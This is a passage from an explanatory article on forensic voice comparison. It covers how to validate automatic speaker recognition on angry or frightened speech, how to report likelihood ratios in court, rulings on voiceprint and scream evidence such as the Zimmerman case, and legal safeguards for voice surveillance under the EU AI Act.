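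Enzinger and Morrison (2017) later tested those features in *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach*. They used recordings of 136 Australian women from a research collection. They imitated the calls by passing phone conversations through simulated mobile and landline connections and adding background noise from the actual tax calls. They imitated the interview by adding echo, audio compression and noise from the actual interview room. They located 8,025 examples of the vowel by hand and measured the pitch and second-formant movement of each. The test used 53 of the women, in 86 same-speaker and 4,628 different-speaker comparisons.

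| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Pitch and the vowel in "no" | 0.834 |
| Automatic system | 0.401 |
| Both combined | 0.360 |
| Automatic system trained on more speakers | 0.363 |

The features the expert had relied on were barely better than no evidence. Adding them to the automatic system helped about as much as training it on another 106 women, but the extra training took far less skilled labour. The automatic system was an older statistical type, so a current one would probably outperform the expert's features by more.

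A statistical model weighed the features, so the test did not measure the expert's own judgement. Half of the imitation calls had three or fewer examples of "no", whereas the calls in the defendant's case had 15, so a test with more examples might have given a figure better than 0.834. Morrison was also not a neutral party, because he had testified for the defence at the trial. None of this makes the expert's untested opinion more reliable.

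In 2017 Enzinger and Morrison wrote that they would not even try to present evidence from a system that performed so poorly. Four years later, both signed the consensus, under which a well-calibrated system with a Cllr of 0.834 passes because it is below the limit of 1. The positions are compatible if the limit only determines whether a system is useful at all. An examiner with a much better system available still has good reason to use it.

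### Software, experts and lay listeners

The Australian test compared software with measurements that people had made by hand on the same recordings, not with listeners' judgments. *From understanding to justifying*, by Juan Durán and three colleagues, cites research in which automatic systems outperformed lay people in some voice comparison tasks. This finding matters because jurors who hear a threatening call may trust their own ears more than a likelihood ratio. But it doesn't show that software would outperform jurors on shouting or crying, or trained linguists on any task.

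Experts are difficult to test because they are slow. If a comparison takes a linguist a day, the 900 pairs in the shopkeeper's test would take years. A linguist might manage 20, and even if all 20 answers were correct, the true error rate could still be about 14%. The Michigan State University examiners made far more comparisons, but only of spectrograms.

Kirchhuebel, Brown and Foulkes (2023) address this problem for linguists who listen to recordings and measure them. Their solution, in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, is mainly to test each expert's competence. Geoffrey Morrison objected, and a reply, *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), accuses him of treating a single procedure as the only acceptable one.

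A court needs to know how often an expert is right on recordings like those in the case. Regular tests of competence are much better than none, but a linguist who passed a test using calm phone calls has not shown any skill with angry ones. Linguists can't be expected to complete a test designed for software. Laboratories could instead give experts and software the same small set of calm–angry pairs, without telling the experts anything else about the speakers. The experts' results would be imprecise, but they could be compared with the software's.

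### Speakers who stay hard to recognise

A system can do well on average in a test and still handle a few people badly. In the 2025 comparison that Yang and colleagues describe, some speakers remained hard to recognise through four generations of systems, so buying newer software won't necessarily help if the suspect is one of them.

Klug and colleagues compared voice messages with phone calls from seven speakers and found that one man was a "phantom", meaning that his recordings had unusually low likelihood ratios when compared with each other as well as with other people's. He remained a phantom whether or not the researchers normalised or calibrated the scores. A system would tend to miss him if he were guilty, but would rarely confuse him with anyone else.

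The researchers ran the test with and without this speaker. This is better than dropping him without reporting it, because the next suspect may be similar. Essery and colleagues excluded men who acted an emotion in an unusual way, so their test can't show how badly a system might perform on such people. An examiner should break down the results by speaker and report how much the Cllr depends on the speaker with the worst results.

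If the police have several calm recordings of the suspect, the examiner can also test the system on his voice by comparing them with each other. If they score poorly under similar conditions, the system has trouble recognising him even when he is calm, and a low score against the voicemail is weak evidence that somebody else left it. Good scores are only partly reassuring, because his voice may still change a lot when he is angry.

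### Where to find real fear and anger

This testing assumes that the examiner can find recordings of angry or frightened people whose identity is certain. Researchers can't ethically terrify volunteers, and people recorded in real fear rarely make a second, calm recording for researchers to compare.

With acted speech, researchers know who is speaking and can record the same people calm and angry, over the same kind of phone line and in the same accent as in the case. They can't establish whether acting changes a voice as real anger does. A bad result on acted speech is still a warning, especially if the actors were fairly restrained, but a good result is weaker evidence of how the system would perform on real anger.

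OSAC advises examiners to check that simulated noise, echo or compression gives results comparable to those from real conditions before they use it in a case. Examiners can't easily do this for simulated fear because they would need recordings of real fear, which are missing.

The investigation of George Zimmerman, who shot the teenager Trayvon Martin in Florida in 2012, shows how badly simulation can go wrong. An emergency call had picked up someone screaming for help in the background. Practitioners working for the prosecution compared the scream with one that Zimmerman had produced on request, although the two differed in stress and in distance from the microphone. The original was also too short for the software, so the practitioners joined copies of it together, which made the file longer without adding any information about the speaker.

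Recordings from past cases contain real emotion, but the speaker's identity may be uncertain or may itself depend on voice evidence. Labelling mistakes can greatly distort the results of a small test. If one of the 30 supposed same-speaker pairs really came from two men, and the system correctly gave it a likelihood ratio of 1/1,000, that one label would add about 0.17 to the Cllr and make a good system look mediocre.

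Emergency calls may be the most promising source of test recordings. A frightened caller often gives a name, officers meet that person minutes later, and some callers then make a calm recorded statement. The police would then have frightened and calm recordings of the same person, along with independent evidence of who was speaking. They would need legal authority to reuse the calls, and probably the callers' consent. Klug and colleagues regard access to data as the main obstacle to testing on real recordings. Angry callers are harder to find this way, but body cameras record many angry people whose names the police later check.

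For the shopkeeper's case, the best practical choice is probably a small set of real recordings of speakers whose identities are certain, plus a larger set of acted speech recorded over a similar phone line. If both sets give a Cllr well below 1 and similar Tippett plots, the examiner has a reasonable basis for proceeding. If they disagree, the real recordings should carry more weight, unless there are so few that one or two speakers determine the result. If only acted speech is available, the examiner has to judge whether it is close enough to the voicemail, and Morrison and colleagues expect the examiner to acknowledge in the report that this judgement is subjective.

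If no suitable test recordings exist, the examiner should decline to use the system. This is an ordinary outcome, as the German police found automatic comparison unsuitable for at least 80% of their cases. Nash (2019), in *The Effect of Acoustic Variability on Automatic Speaker Recognition Systems*, accepted the systems of the time for work before a forensic examination, but considered them unsuitable for broad forensic use because poor recordings lost too much speech information. Systems have improved since then, but testing them for a case still requires suitable recordings.

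### Trusting a system that nobody fully understands

Even when a system passes the test, the examiner cannot explain why two embeddings are close together. Durán and his colleagues argue that this need not prevent the system's use. On their view, called computational reliabilism, people can be justified in believing a system's output if they have good grounds for thinking it is reliable, much as they can trust a weather forecast without knowing any meteorology.

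The grounds are technical, scientific and social. Technical grounds include low error rates, good calibration and tests on representative recordings. Scientific grounds include the well-established fact that voices carry information about identity. Social grounds include published review, professional standards and qualified experts, which judges can assess more easily than a Cllr.

Their example of a system that fails is a network that supposedly recognised criminals from photographs of their faces with about 90% accuracy. The police had supplied the criminals' photographs, while the others came from the web, so the network may only have learned to tell the two sources apart. There is also no sound theory that a face reveals criminality. High accuracy was therefore not enough to justify believing the output.

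Voice comparison has a much better scientific basis, but a careless test can contain the same flaw. If each man in the test used his own phone for both recordings, the system might score well by recognising the phones instead of the voices. Klug and colleagues cite Nash's suggestion that recordings with the same audio compression may produce artificially good results. An examiner who can't inspect the system therefore has to be especially careful that the two recordings in each test pair differ in the same ways as the recordings in the case.

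The argument is persuasive for recordings that laboratories can test. Insisting on a full explanation would also exclude much human expertise, since a linguist can't fully explain how she recognises a voice either. But Durán and his colleagues admit that some grounds may be unavailable, for example when a company keeps its training data secret, and that a few strong grounds can then have too much influence. They suggest relying more on experts and social grounds when technical details are missing. That would be risky for an angry voicemail, because the experts would lack the same evidence as everyone else.

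Yang and colleagues recommend limiting claims about identity to the conditions in which a system has performed well, including the speaker's emotional state. A laboratory with excellent results on calm phone calls can trust its likelihood ratios for such calls, but it needs results from people who were shouting before it can trust them for the voicemail.

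## Reporting the result and presenting it in court

Suppose the examiner in the shopkeeper's case has found suitable recordings, the system has passed its test, and the comparison has produced a likelihood ratio of 7.4. A judge and jury can easily mistake that number for the probability that the suspect is guilty. If the report leaves out the caller's anger, they also can't tell how much that anger affected the number.

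### What the report should contain

Morrison and Thompson (2017), in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, set out a 13-step procedure for an analysis that an American court might accept. They want another examiner to be able to repeat the work from the report and working notes. For the voicemail, the report would have to give the two propositions, the seconds of usable speech in each recording, the source of the reference recordings and the results of the validation test. It would also describe how the man sounds in each recording. Without that description, the court can't check the choice of data, which *From understanding to justifying* calls the most important judgement left to the expert.

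Morrison and Thompson say the examiner should finish and test the system before running the actual comparison, and not change the result afterward. This seems to rule out trying a second calibration when colleagues disagree about whether the caller is angry or frightened. The examiner can avoid the problem by planning both calibrations in advance and reporting both results, whatever they are.

A short conclusion for the shopkeeper's case might read:

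> The voicemail contains 15 seconds of a man shouting, and the interview contains calm speech. The similarity score between them is about 7 times more probable if Mr A left the voicemail while angry than if another man with a Yorkshire accent left it while angry. The figure of 7 is not the probability that Mr A left the voicemail. It is based on recordings of 30 other men, each speaking both calmly and angrily. In tests on those men, about one result in six supported the wrong conclusion. Their anger was acted, and real anger may affect the result differently.

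An example of an unsound conclusion is "The voice on the voicemail matches Mr A's." From this, the court learns that the voices are similar, but not how many other men would sound as similar. Morrison and Thompson explain the difference with hair colour. If a criminal and a suspect are both blond, the same match gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25 (100/80) where 80% of the local population is blond, and 100 (100/1) where only 1% is.

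The word "match" also doesn't show the threshold or how far the score is from it. Scores just above and far above the threshold both become a "match", while a score just below it becomes a "non-match", even though it is almost the same as one just above. "Consistent with" has the same weakness as "match" because it describes only similarity.

Some experts add that they hold their opinion "to a reasonable degree of scientific certainty". Courts originally asked for this phrase to keep experts within the limits of their science, but scientists don't use it and it has no defined meaning. The US National Commission on Forensic Science and a presidential advisory council recommended in 2016 that experts stop using it.

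There is less agreement about whether to report a margin of error. If the tests gave an interval of ±0.6 orders of magnitude, the 7.4 could easily have been anything from about 2 to 29. Some examiners would report that range. Others object on philosophical grounds and instead use a statistical method that moves the ratio towards 1. For an emotional recording I would want the range reported, so that the court knows another recording of the same angry man might have given much weaker evidence.

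### Why the ratio is not the probability of guilt

The ratio shows how much the voice evidence should change the odds that the suspect is the caller. It can't supply the odds to start from, which depend on everything else the court knows. The calculation is

odds after the voice evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio,

and odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x / (1 + x). For a ratio of 7.4:

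| Odds before the voice evidence | Odds after it | Probability that the suspect is the caller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.0074 to 1 | 0.7% |
| 1 to 100 | 0.074 to 1 | 7% |
| 1 to 10 | 0.74 to 1 | 43% |
| Even | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 to 1 | 74 to 1 | 99% |

If about a thousand other men could have left the voicemail and nothing else points to the former partner, he is still very unlikely to be the caller. If the other evidence already makes him as likely as not to be the caller, the same likelihood ratio raises the probability to 88%. An examiner who tells the jury "there is an 88% probability that this is his voice" has assumed even odds, perhaps without noticing, and so has judged the other evidence, which is the jury's job.

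The prosecutor's fallacy is to treat the likelihood ratio as the final odds. The mistake is easy to make because the correct and incorrect statements sound similar. "The score is 7.4 times more probable if he is the caller than if he is not" is correct, but "he is 7.4 times more likely to be the caller than not" is true only if the odds were even to begin with. Morrison and Thompson note that judges, journalists, defence lawyers and forensic examiners also make this mistake.

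A defence lawyer can make the opposite mistake and argue that the voice evidence is worthless because it fits so many people. In the invented example, about 2% of strangers would score 4 or more, or about 23 men in a population of a thousand. But the former partner may also have had a motive, and his phone may have been near the mast that carried the call. Few of those 23 men would share these facts, and the voice evidence still strengthens the case against him.

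The starting odds also have to fit the reference population. That population consists of men with Yorkshire accents, so the jury can use the accent to decide who could have made the call, but should not count it again afterwards.

Even certainty about the speaker would not establish guilt. The former partner might admit he left the voicemail but say it was a drunken joke, and the likelihood ratio has no bearing on that defence.

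### Putting the ratio into words

Many laboratories translate the ratio into a phrase from a fixed scale. Morrison and Thompson reproduce the one used by Sweden's national forensic laboratory:

| Likelihood ratio | What the results do |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 or more | Extremely strongly support the same speaker |
| 6,000 to 1,000,000 | Strongly support the same speaker |
| 100 to 6,000 | Support the same speaker |
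| 6 to 100 | Support the same speaker to some extent |
| Between 1/6 and 6 | Support neither proposition |

Four more levels express the same degrees of support for the speakers being different. On this scale, ratios of 7.4 and 99 would both be reported as "support to some extent", though the second is 13 times as strong. The ratio of 0.08 that came from ignoring the caller's anger would get the same phrase, but in support of different speakers. The same phrase can also cover different ratios on different scales. "Strong support" starts at 6,000 in Sweden but covers ratios from 1,000 to 10,000 on another forensic scale, so a ratio of 2,000 would be "strong" only on the second.

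Experts who choose a phrase by judgement instead of calculating a likelihood ratio may choose one that is much too strong. The best evidence comes from comparisons of faces. Aggadi, Moreton and Busey (2026), in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, reanalysed several tests of facial examiners. In one, 57 examiners each judged 20 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale, and the researchers estimated a likelihood ratio for each pair from the spread of answers. For the pair with the strongest evidence, 30 of the 57 examiners chose "strong support for same person", but the estimated ratio was only about 27.

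The raw counts give a similar figure. Examiners chose that phrase in 158 of 684 judgements when the photographs showed the same person, and in 4 of 456 when they showed different people. The phrase was therefore about 26 times as common when the person was the same, whereas a reader might take "strong" to mean 1,000 times. Aggadi and colleagues conclude that examiners overstate the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

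That conclusion may be too severe. The test used only 20 pairs, chosen partly for their difficulty, and the figure of 26 depends on four wrong answers. A test this small could hardly have produced a ratio in the thousands. It also tested faces, and voice examiners may not exaggerate by the same amount. But an examiner who listens to an angry voicemail and writes "strong support" is making the same kind of judgement, usually with less feedback about past mistakes. It is safer to print the calculated number, with the phrase and the whole scale beside it.

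### How practice differs

Laboratories don't agree on what kind of answer to give. Chinese standards provide for categorical conclusions about whether the speaker is the same. In its reporting guideline, the European network ENFSI recommends that examiners use likelihood ratios to state how strongly the findings support one proposition over an alternative. Some British practitioners adopted a different framework in 2007, in which the examiner first decides whether two voices are "consistent" and then judges how distinctive their shared features are.

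The United States has no single required method for voice comparison. The FBI compared spectrograms in investigations until 2011, then switched to automatic systems. By 2017, its policy was not to give voice comparison evidence in court.

In a survey Interpol published in 2016, 44 law enforcement agencies said they could identify speakers, but their practices varied. Twenty used an automatic system under human supervision and 9 used a fully automatic one, though an agency could name several methods. Twenty-two reported results as "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive", while 18 used likelihood ratios in numbers or words. Some agencies were probably describing investigations, where a categorical conclusion does less harm than in a trial.

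Automatic systems seem to be spreading. In a 2011 survey, 7 of 35 practitioners (20%) used one as their main approach, compared with about 41% in the 2019 survey. The surveys reached different people and asked different questions, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Older methods have also stayed in use longer than the science justifies. In the Interpol survey, 21 agencies still compared spectrograms. Yang and colleagues quote OSAC's 2024 guide as saying that the wider speaker recognition community has rejected and discredited the belief that voiceprints are valid.

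### How American courts treated voiceprints

American judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert. The older test, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), requires that the method be generally accepted in its field. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to assess scientific validity more directly. They now consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, what its error rate is, and whether there are standards for its use, with general acceptance as only one factor. Many states have followed Daubert, but some, including California and New York, still used versions of Frye when Morrison and Thompson wrote.

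Some courts rejected voiceprint evidence early on. In *People v. King* (1968), a California appeals court overturned an arson conviction after Lawrence Kersta had used voiceprints to identify the defendant as the speaker in a television interview about the Watts riots. The court found that the method lacked general acceptance. In *United States v. Addison* (1974), a federal appeals court in Washington also held that the trial judge should have excluded voiceprint evidence, but upheld the convictions because the other evidence was strong.

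Other courts admitted voiceprints, including the supreme courts of Maine in 1978 and Ohio in 1983. Both declined to make general acceptance the test, in separate cases called *State v. Williams*. By one count of published rulings, courts admitted such evidence 22 times and excluded it 15 times between 1967 and 1999.

These disagreements had a lot to do with whom the judges counted as scientists. In *State v. Gortarez* (1984), Arizona's supreme court looked to impartial experts in fields from acoustics to linguistics, reviewed 43 publications and found no general acceptance of voiceprints. In *State v. Coon* (1999), an Alaskan trial court consulted only scientists who had used the technique, and found that they accepted it. Morrison and Thompson cite a legal treatise that found that, throughout the Frye cases, courts always excluded voiceprints when they defined the field broadly and always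 admitted them when they defined it narrowly.

*United States v. Angleton* (2003) was the turning point. This time the defence offered the voiceprint evidence, and after a long hearing the federal judge excluded it, partly because the method's error rate was unknown and could vary considerably with the conditions. As of 2017, Morrison and Thompson knew of no later reported case in which voiceprint evidence had survived a Daubert challenge.

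Courts sometimes reached a sensible result for a poor reason. In *State v. Forty* (2009), Vermont's supreme court upheld the exclusion of a voiceprint because the examiner had compared eight words and the practitioners' own standard required ten. People who already believed in the method wrote that standard, so meeting it would have been weak evidence that the method works. Morrison and Thompson call it absurd to suppose that two more words would have made the evidence acceptable.

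If a court excludes the expert, jurors may have to compare the voices themselves. In *United States v. Arce-Lopez* (2013), a federal judge in Puerto Rico thought jurors were well equipped to do this. Later research casts doubt on that. According to Lab Manager, a lawyer once asked Geoffrey Morrison in court why the judge couldn't simply listen. Morrison and his colleagues then tested listeners against their automatic system, and the system outperformed every listener.

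### An automatic system under challenge

In 2015 prosecutors in New York asked a federal court to admit the results of an automatic system in *United States v. Ahmed*, a terrorism case. According to Identity Week's *US prosecutors want voice biometrics for terror case*, they told the judge that they knew of no federal court that had ruled on the technique. A Swedish examiner had compared calls by one defendant, Mohammed Yusuf, with two intercepted calls and a video of a masked man. The speakers mixed Swedish, Somali and Arabic.

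The examiner reasonably defined the relevant population as young Somali-Swedish men from the Stockholm area. He entered roughly 11,000 recordings into a program called Batvox, but estimated that only 10 to 20 were of Somali-Swedish speakers. Batvox selected the 45 recordings most like Yusuf's as the reference population, so Somali-Swedish speakers made up less than half of it, even if all of them were selected. The comparison was therefore partly between a man with a Somali accent and men without one, which could make an innocent man look like a match because of his accent. Comparing an angry caller with calm speakers involves the same kind of error, though it would more often favour the suspect.

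For the video, Batvox first gave a likelihood ratio of 35. The examiner added recordings meant to correct for the difference in microphones, ran the software again and got 158. He then described the automatic result as "extremely strong support", a phrase he reserved on his own scale for ratios of a million or more. He explained that an experienced analyst could judge a result from mismatched recordings better than the machine. That might be true, but after working on 350 to 400 cases he had never, as far as he knew, received the results of a blind test.

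The prosecution argued that Batvox had done well in an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that 55 organisations owned a copy. The examiner said that most experts agreed on combining all the available methods, as he had done. Morrison and Thompson reply that the company had entered a research system in that evaluation, not the version it sold, and that sales don't prove validity. Above all, nobody had tested the whole combination of software, listening and personal judgement that produced the final opinion. Morrison had advised Yusuf's defence, so he was not a neutral critic, but the court could have checked these points itself.

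The case ended in a plea bargain before the judge ruled. A ruling would have had limited value as a precedent if Morrison and Thompson are right that each case needs a new decision based on its accent, speaking style and recording conditions.

A December 2023 amendment to the federal rule on expert evidence made it more explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements. One requirement is that the expert's methods were reliably applied to the facts of the case. A prosecutor relying on a recording of angry speech therefore can't leave it to the defence to prove that the system fails on such speech.

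### The screams in the Zimmerman case

The ruling most relevant to emotional recordings came from Florida in 2013, in the case of George Zimmerman, who said he had shot Trayvon Martin in self-defence. It therefore mattered which of the two had been screaming on a neighbour's emergency call shortly before the shooting.

Two newspapers hired experts before the prosecution did. According to For-Sci-Law (2013), Alan Reich, working for the *Washington Post*, concluded that Martin was yelling "I'm begging you" and "stop". Tom Owen, working for the *Orlando Sentinel*, ruled out Zimmerman, partly with voice recognition software. The experts had Zimmerman's ordinary speech from his call to the police. HeraldNet's *Zimmerman judge* reports that Owen had no recording of Martin at the time. He therefore could not have compared the two possible speakers.

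Other experts reached different conclusions about the same few seconds of sound. The Christian Science Monitor's *Trayvon Martin* describes two reports commissioned by the prosecution. One attributed the screams to Martin, and the other attributed them to a mixture of Martin's and Zimmerman's voices. Legal Insurrection reports that an analyst consulted by ABC News thought the screams were more likely Zimmerman's "by a significant margin".

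The scientific argument for admitting the evidence was that examiners had listened to voices and measured their spectra for decades, and that these methods could be applied to any sound a person makes. Owen also relied on a difference, testifying that "the screams don't match at all". Excluding a speaker may seem easier than identifying one, since a single clear difference could be enough.

A man's scream should differ from his ordinary speech even more than his angry speech does, so a poor match between scream and speech is weak evidence that someone else screamed. The experts Peter French, George Doddington, James Wayman and the FBI's Hirotaka Nakasone testified for the defence. Nakasone considered only about two seconds of the screaming usable. French and Doddington called the prosecution experts' techniques "ridiculous".

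Judge Debra Nelson excluded both prosecution experts on 22 June, in a 12-page order. The extracts printed in Legal Insurrection's *Zimmerman Trial* (2013) show that she found listening and spectral analysis generally accepted, and "biometric analysis" less so, but she considered it new to apply these methods to the screams in this call. There was no evidence that anyone had tested the experts' techniques and found them reliable, and she accepted the defence experts' opinion that nobody could reliably compare normal speech with these screams.

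The judge considered separately the words that Reich said he could hear after amplifying the recording. No other witness could hear them. His report for the newspaper differed significantly from his report for the prosecution, and he didn't explain why. The judge had also heard testimony about listener bias, in which people who know the background of a case hear what they expect. She ruled that Reich's evidence about the words would confuse the issues and mislead the jury.

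The order still allowed both sides to play the recording and to call people who knew the voices. At trial, Martin's mother and Zimmerman's mother each testified that the screams were her own son's. Unlike the listeners in the scream experiments, each mother knew her son's voice well, but she may never have heard him scream in terror, and she had strong reasons to believe the screams were his. The jury acquitted Zimmerman, but its verdict doesn't show who screamed.

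Florida has since moved from the Frye test to Daubert, as Carlton Fields' *Florida appellate court embraces Daubert standard* explains. These experts would probably have failed Daubert too, because they had no test results for screams. The order doesn't mean courts should exclude every emotional recording. An angry voicemail with 15 seconds of clear words contains much more information about the speaker than a scream, and an examiner can test a system on similar speech.

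### Questions for the examiner

A judge or defence lawyer doesn't need to understand neural networks to find the weak points in a report. These questions would have exposed most of the problems in the cases above:

1. What two propositions did you compare, and is the caller in the same emotional state in both?
2. How many seconds of the disputed speaker's voice did you use? Did you repeat or join any pieces to make the recording longer?
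3. Who decided that the caller sounded angry, and what did that person already know about the case? Did anyone disagree?
4. Whose voices are in the reference population? Do they have the right accent, and did each person provide one calm and one angry recording?
5. Did you test the whole method on recordings like these, including any judgement you added yourself? Morrison and Thompson would expect at least tens of same-speaker pairs and hundreds of different-speaker pairs.
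6. In that test, how often did the result favour the wrong side, and how badly did it do on the worst speaker?
7. What other comparisons did you run, and what were the results? Did you change anything after seeing the first score?
8. Is the number in your report the one that the software produced? If you replaced it with a phrase, which scale did you use, and what ratios does that phrase cover?
9. What would the ratio have been if you had treated the caller as frightened instead of angry, and did you plan that calculation in advance?
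10. Are you giving the probability of the findings or the probability that my client is the caller? If it is the second, what odds did you start from?
11. What result would have made you decline to give an opinion, and when did you last decline one?

A prosecutor should ask the same questions when the defence relies on a low score to argue that somebody else made an angry call.

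## Safeguards for voice identification in surveillance

Few people affected by a voice alert will get to question an examiner, because a prison can restrict a man's phone calls, or an immigration agency can start investigating his sister, without going to court. Safeguards for surveillance therefore have to apply before the first search. Many already exist in law, but few would reveal that a system had made an error because the speaker was upset.

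### Legal basis and authorisation

Lawmakers require a legal basis, and sometimes a judge's permission, so that agencies don't search everybody's calls just to see what turns up. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. It regulates "remote biometric identification", which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data, including their voices, with a database.

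The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban on live identification applies only if the system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. A police microphone system that recognised voices live in a railway station would meet all four conditions. Member states can pass laws allowing three exceptions: searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life; and finding suspects in certain serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, but in an emergency police can start first and request approval within 24 hours.

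Different rules cover retrospective identification, such as a search of recorded calls. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They don't need it for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain the difference and list voices from lawful interception among the material police may use for a first identification. So police could compare an anonymous threat with a voice database to find out who made it without authorisation, but they would need authorisation to search for a named suspect in other calls.

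The draft also requires authorisation when police use a system to confirm, for use as evidence, that a known suspect appears in footage of a crime. Under the draft, a single audio recording of a suspect can count as a database. If the Commission keeps this wording, a forensic comparison between a voicemail and a single suspect's interview might need authorisation too.

Neither the ban nor the authorisation rule seems to cover live monitoring of phone calls. The Act defines a publicly accessible space as a physical space, so the ban doesn't appear to apply to a phone line, and the authorisation rule in Article 26 covers only retrospective systems. Software that identified prisoners during calls would count as high-risk and be subject to the general duties for such systems. Neither rule would clearly require a judge's permission, but national interception laws might.

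Many of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them but left the live ban in place:

| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Police data-protection directive | May 2018 |
| Ban on live identification in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for retrospective identification, including authorisation | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
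| The same duties, for public authorities' systems already in use by then and not significantly redesigned | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Until then, the main EU-wide limit on searching recorded calls is the police data-protection directive, Directive 2016/680. It allows police to use biometric data to identify someone only where this is strictly necessary, and normally only where a law authorises it. The directive has no specific rules on voice searches, and much therefore depends on national law.

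The UK has similar general rules. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, police may identify someone by voice only with consent or when strictly necessary, and must also meet further conditions. The detailed rules on keeping fingerprints and DNA in England and Wales don't cover voice profiles. In December 2025 the Home Office began consulting on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies.

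The United States has no general federal statute on voice biometrics, and its constitution offers limited protection. In *United States v. Dionisio* (1973), the Supreme Court let a grand jury order about 20 people to record their voices for comparison with intercepted calls. It reasoned that nobody can expect the sound of their voice to stay private. The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* cites Aaron Mackey, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who argued in 2019 that making voiceprints in jails could still be an illegal search and seizure. *Dionisio* is a serious obstacle to that argument, although it concerned short samples for one investigation, not a permanent database.

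A judge who authorises a search before it runs has no score to examine and so cannot detect an error caused by emotion. But the judge can ask what kind of speech the suspect's profile came from and limit which calls the agency searches.

### Enrolment and consent

Consent is supposed to prevent agencies and companies from taking voiceprints secretly, and some American consumer laws require it. Illinois requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting voiceprints. *Walmart sued over alleged voiceprint collection from customer calls* (Kimery, 2026) reports a proposed class action that accuses the retailer of failing to do so. But the Illinois law exempts state and local agencies and their contractors, so it wouldn't help someone phoning a county jail.

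Consent can also remove a person's protection. Kimery (2026) reports that a judge dismissed a California voiceprint suit against Meta because the plaintiff had authorised the use of his voice data. A prisoner may have to authorise the same use to phone home, and Mackey objected that people in jail agree because they would otherwise lose contact with their families. Officials at the Fort Bend County jail in Texas told reporters that the jail took a voiceprint from everyone who entered, which would include people who had not been convicted of anything.

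Asking for consent does not reduce errors on emotional speech and may slightly increase them. Someone who knowingly records a sample will probably speak calmly, whereas a profile built from old calls may include some arguments. An agency that enrols people openly should therefore expect to miss more of their angry calls and test for this.

### Relatives who answer the phone

Monitoring software can analyse the voice of a prisoner's mother as easily as the prisoner's, even though she has never enrolled her voice. The Next Web reports that LEO Technologies has not disclosed whether its prison product, Verus Voice AI, enrols or keeps the voices of people outside prison. Manríquez reported that ICE's plans do include people on the outside.

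A recorded warning at the start of the call makes a mother choose between being monitored and hanging up on her son. American courts have generally treated staying on the line after such a warning as consent to the recording, but that doesn't settle whether she has also agreed to a permanent voice profile. Under the European Commission's draft, informing people is not enough to make them active participants, so a warning wouldn't take the search out of the high-risk category. The EU's police data-protection directive also requires authorities to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects and people who are merely their contacts.

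The draft guidelines may leave a loophole for software that links recordings without naming the speaker, for example by establishing only that the same unknown woman appears in twelve calls. One passage says that linking criminal cases through biometric samples is not identification. Another treats comparing a burglar's face with traces from other crime scenes as an initial identification, which is high-risk. The final version should resolve this inconsistency, because an agency could collect nameless profiles for years and add the names later.

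If a prison's phone system records each end of a call separately, the prison can check the prisoner's voice without ever computing an embedding for the other person's. If police have authorisation to look for a fugitive who may be phoning in, the software could compare the outside voice only with the fugitive's profile and delete the embedding immediately if it doesn't match. These limits would also stop a mother's distress during one call from becoming part of a permanent profile.

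### Limits on the search

From December 2027, the AI Act will forbid police from using retrospective identification without a link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat or a missing person. One prohibited use described in the draft guidelines is regularly checking video from transport hubs for anyone of potential interest. A standing search of all prison calls for anyone of interest looks much the same, so the Act would probably prohibit it too. American law has no general equivalent.

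The Act's separate ban on scraping the internet for biometric databases covers only facial images. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* gives voice samples as an example of data the ban doesn't cover. Police who collected voices from social media would still have to comply with data-protection law.

PIN checks could also be exempt from the high-risk rules. The European Commission excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. But its draft says a border gate would lose this exemption if it compared a traveller's face with a criminal database at the same time. A prison system that went on to search for whoever had borrowed the PIN would presumably lose it too.

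Narrowing a search is one of the few legal safeguards that directly improves accuracy. In the earlier example, most alerts from a search of 50,000 calls were false. Suppose a judge limits the search to 200 calls to a threatened witness and her family, including five from the target. With the same error rates as before, about 96% of alerts would be correct if everyone were calm. If every call were heated, the system would make more false matches and miss 40% of the target's calls, but about 75% of alerts would still be correct. Investigators could listen to all 200 calls themselves to find the two it missed.

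### Testing before purchase

Testing is the safeguard most likely to reveal errors caused by emotional speech, but only if the buyer includes agitated speech from people whose voice profiles were recorded when they were calm.

The postponed duties include the AI Act's accuracy requirements for suppliers and a rule on input data for users of high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, users who control the input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A regulator could reasonably read this as covering a voice profile made entirely from calm speech, though the text doesn't mention emotion.

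In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office directed federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. An agency that describes its alerts as only leads could argue that the system doesn't qualify. According to The Next Web, LEO already holds a federal schedule contract and three Texas purchasing contracts, which let agencies, including state and local ones, buy Verus Voice AI without a new procurement or a public debate.

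### Thresholds and logs

An operator who can lower the threshold until a suspect matches can produce an alert against almost anyone. The agency should therefore fix the threshold in advance, and the software should record every change, who made it and why. EU police data-protection law already requires logs of who consulted or disclosed personal data. The AI Act will add a duty to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

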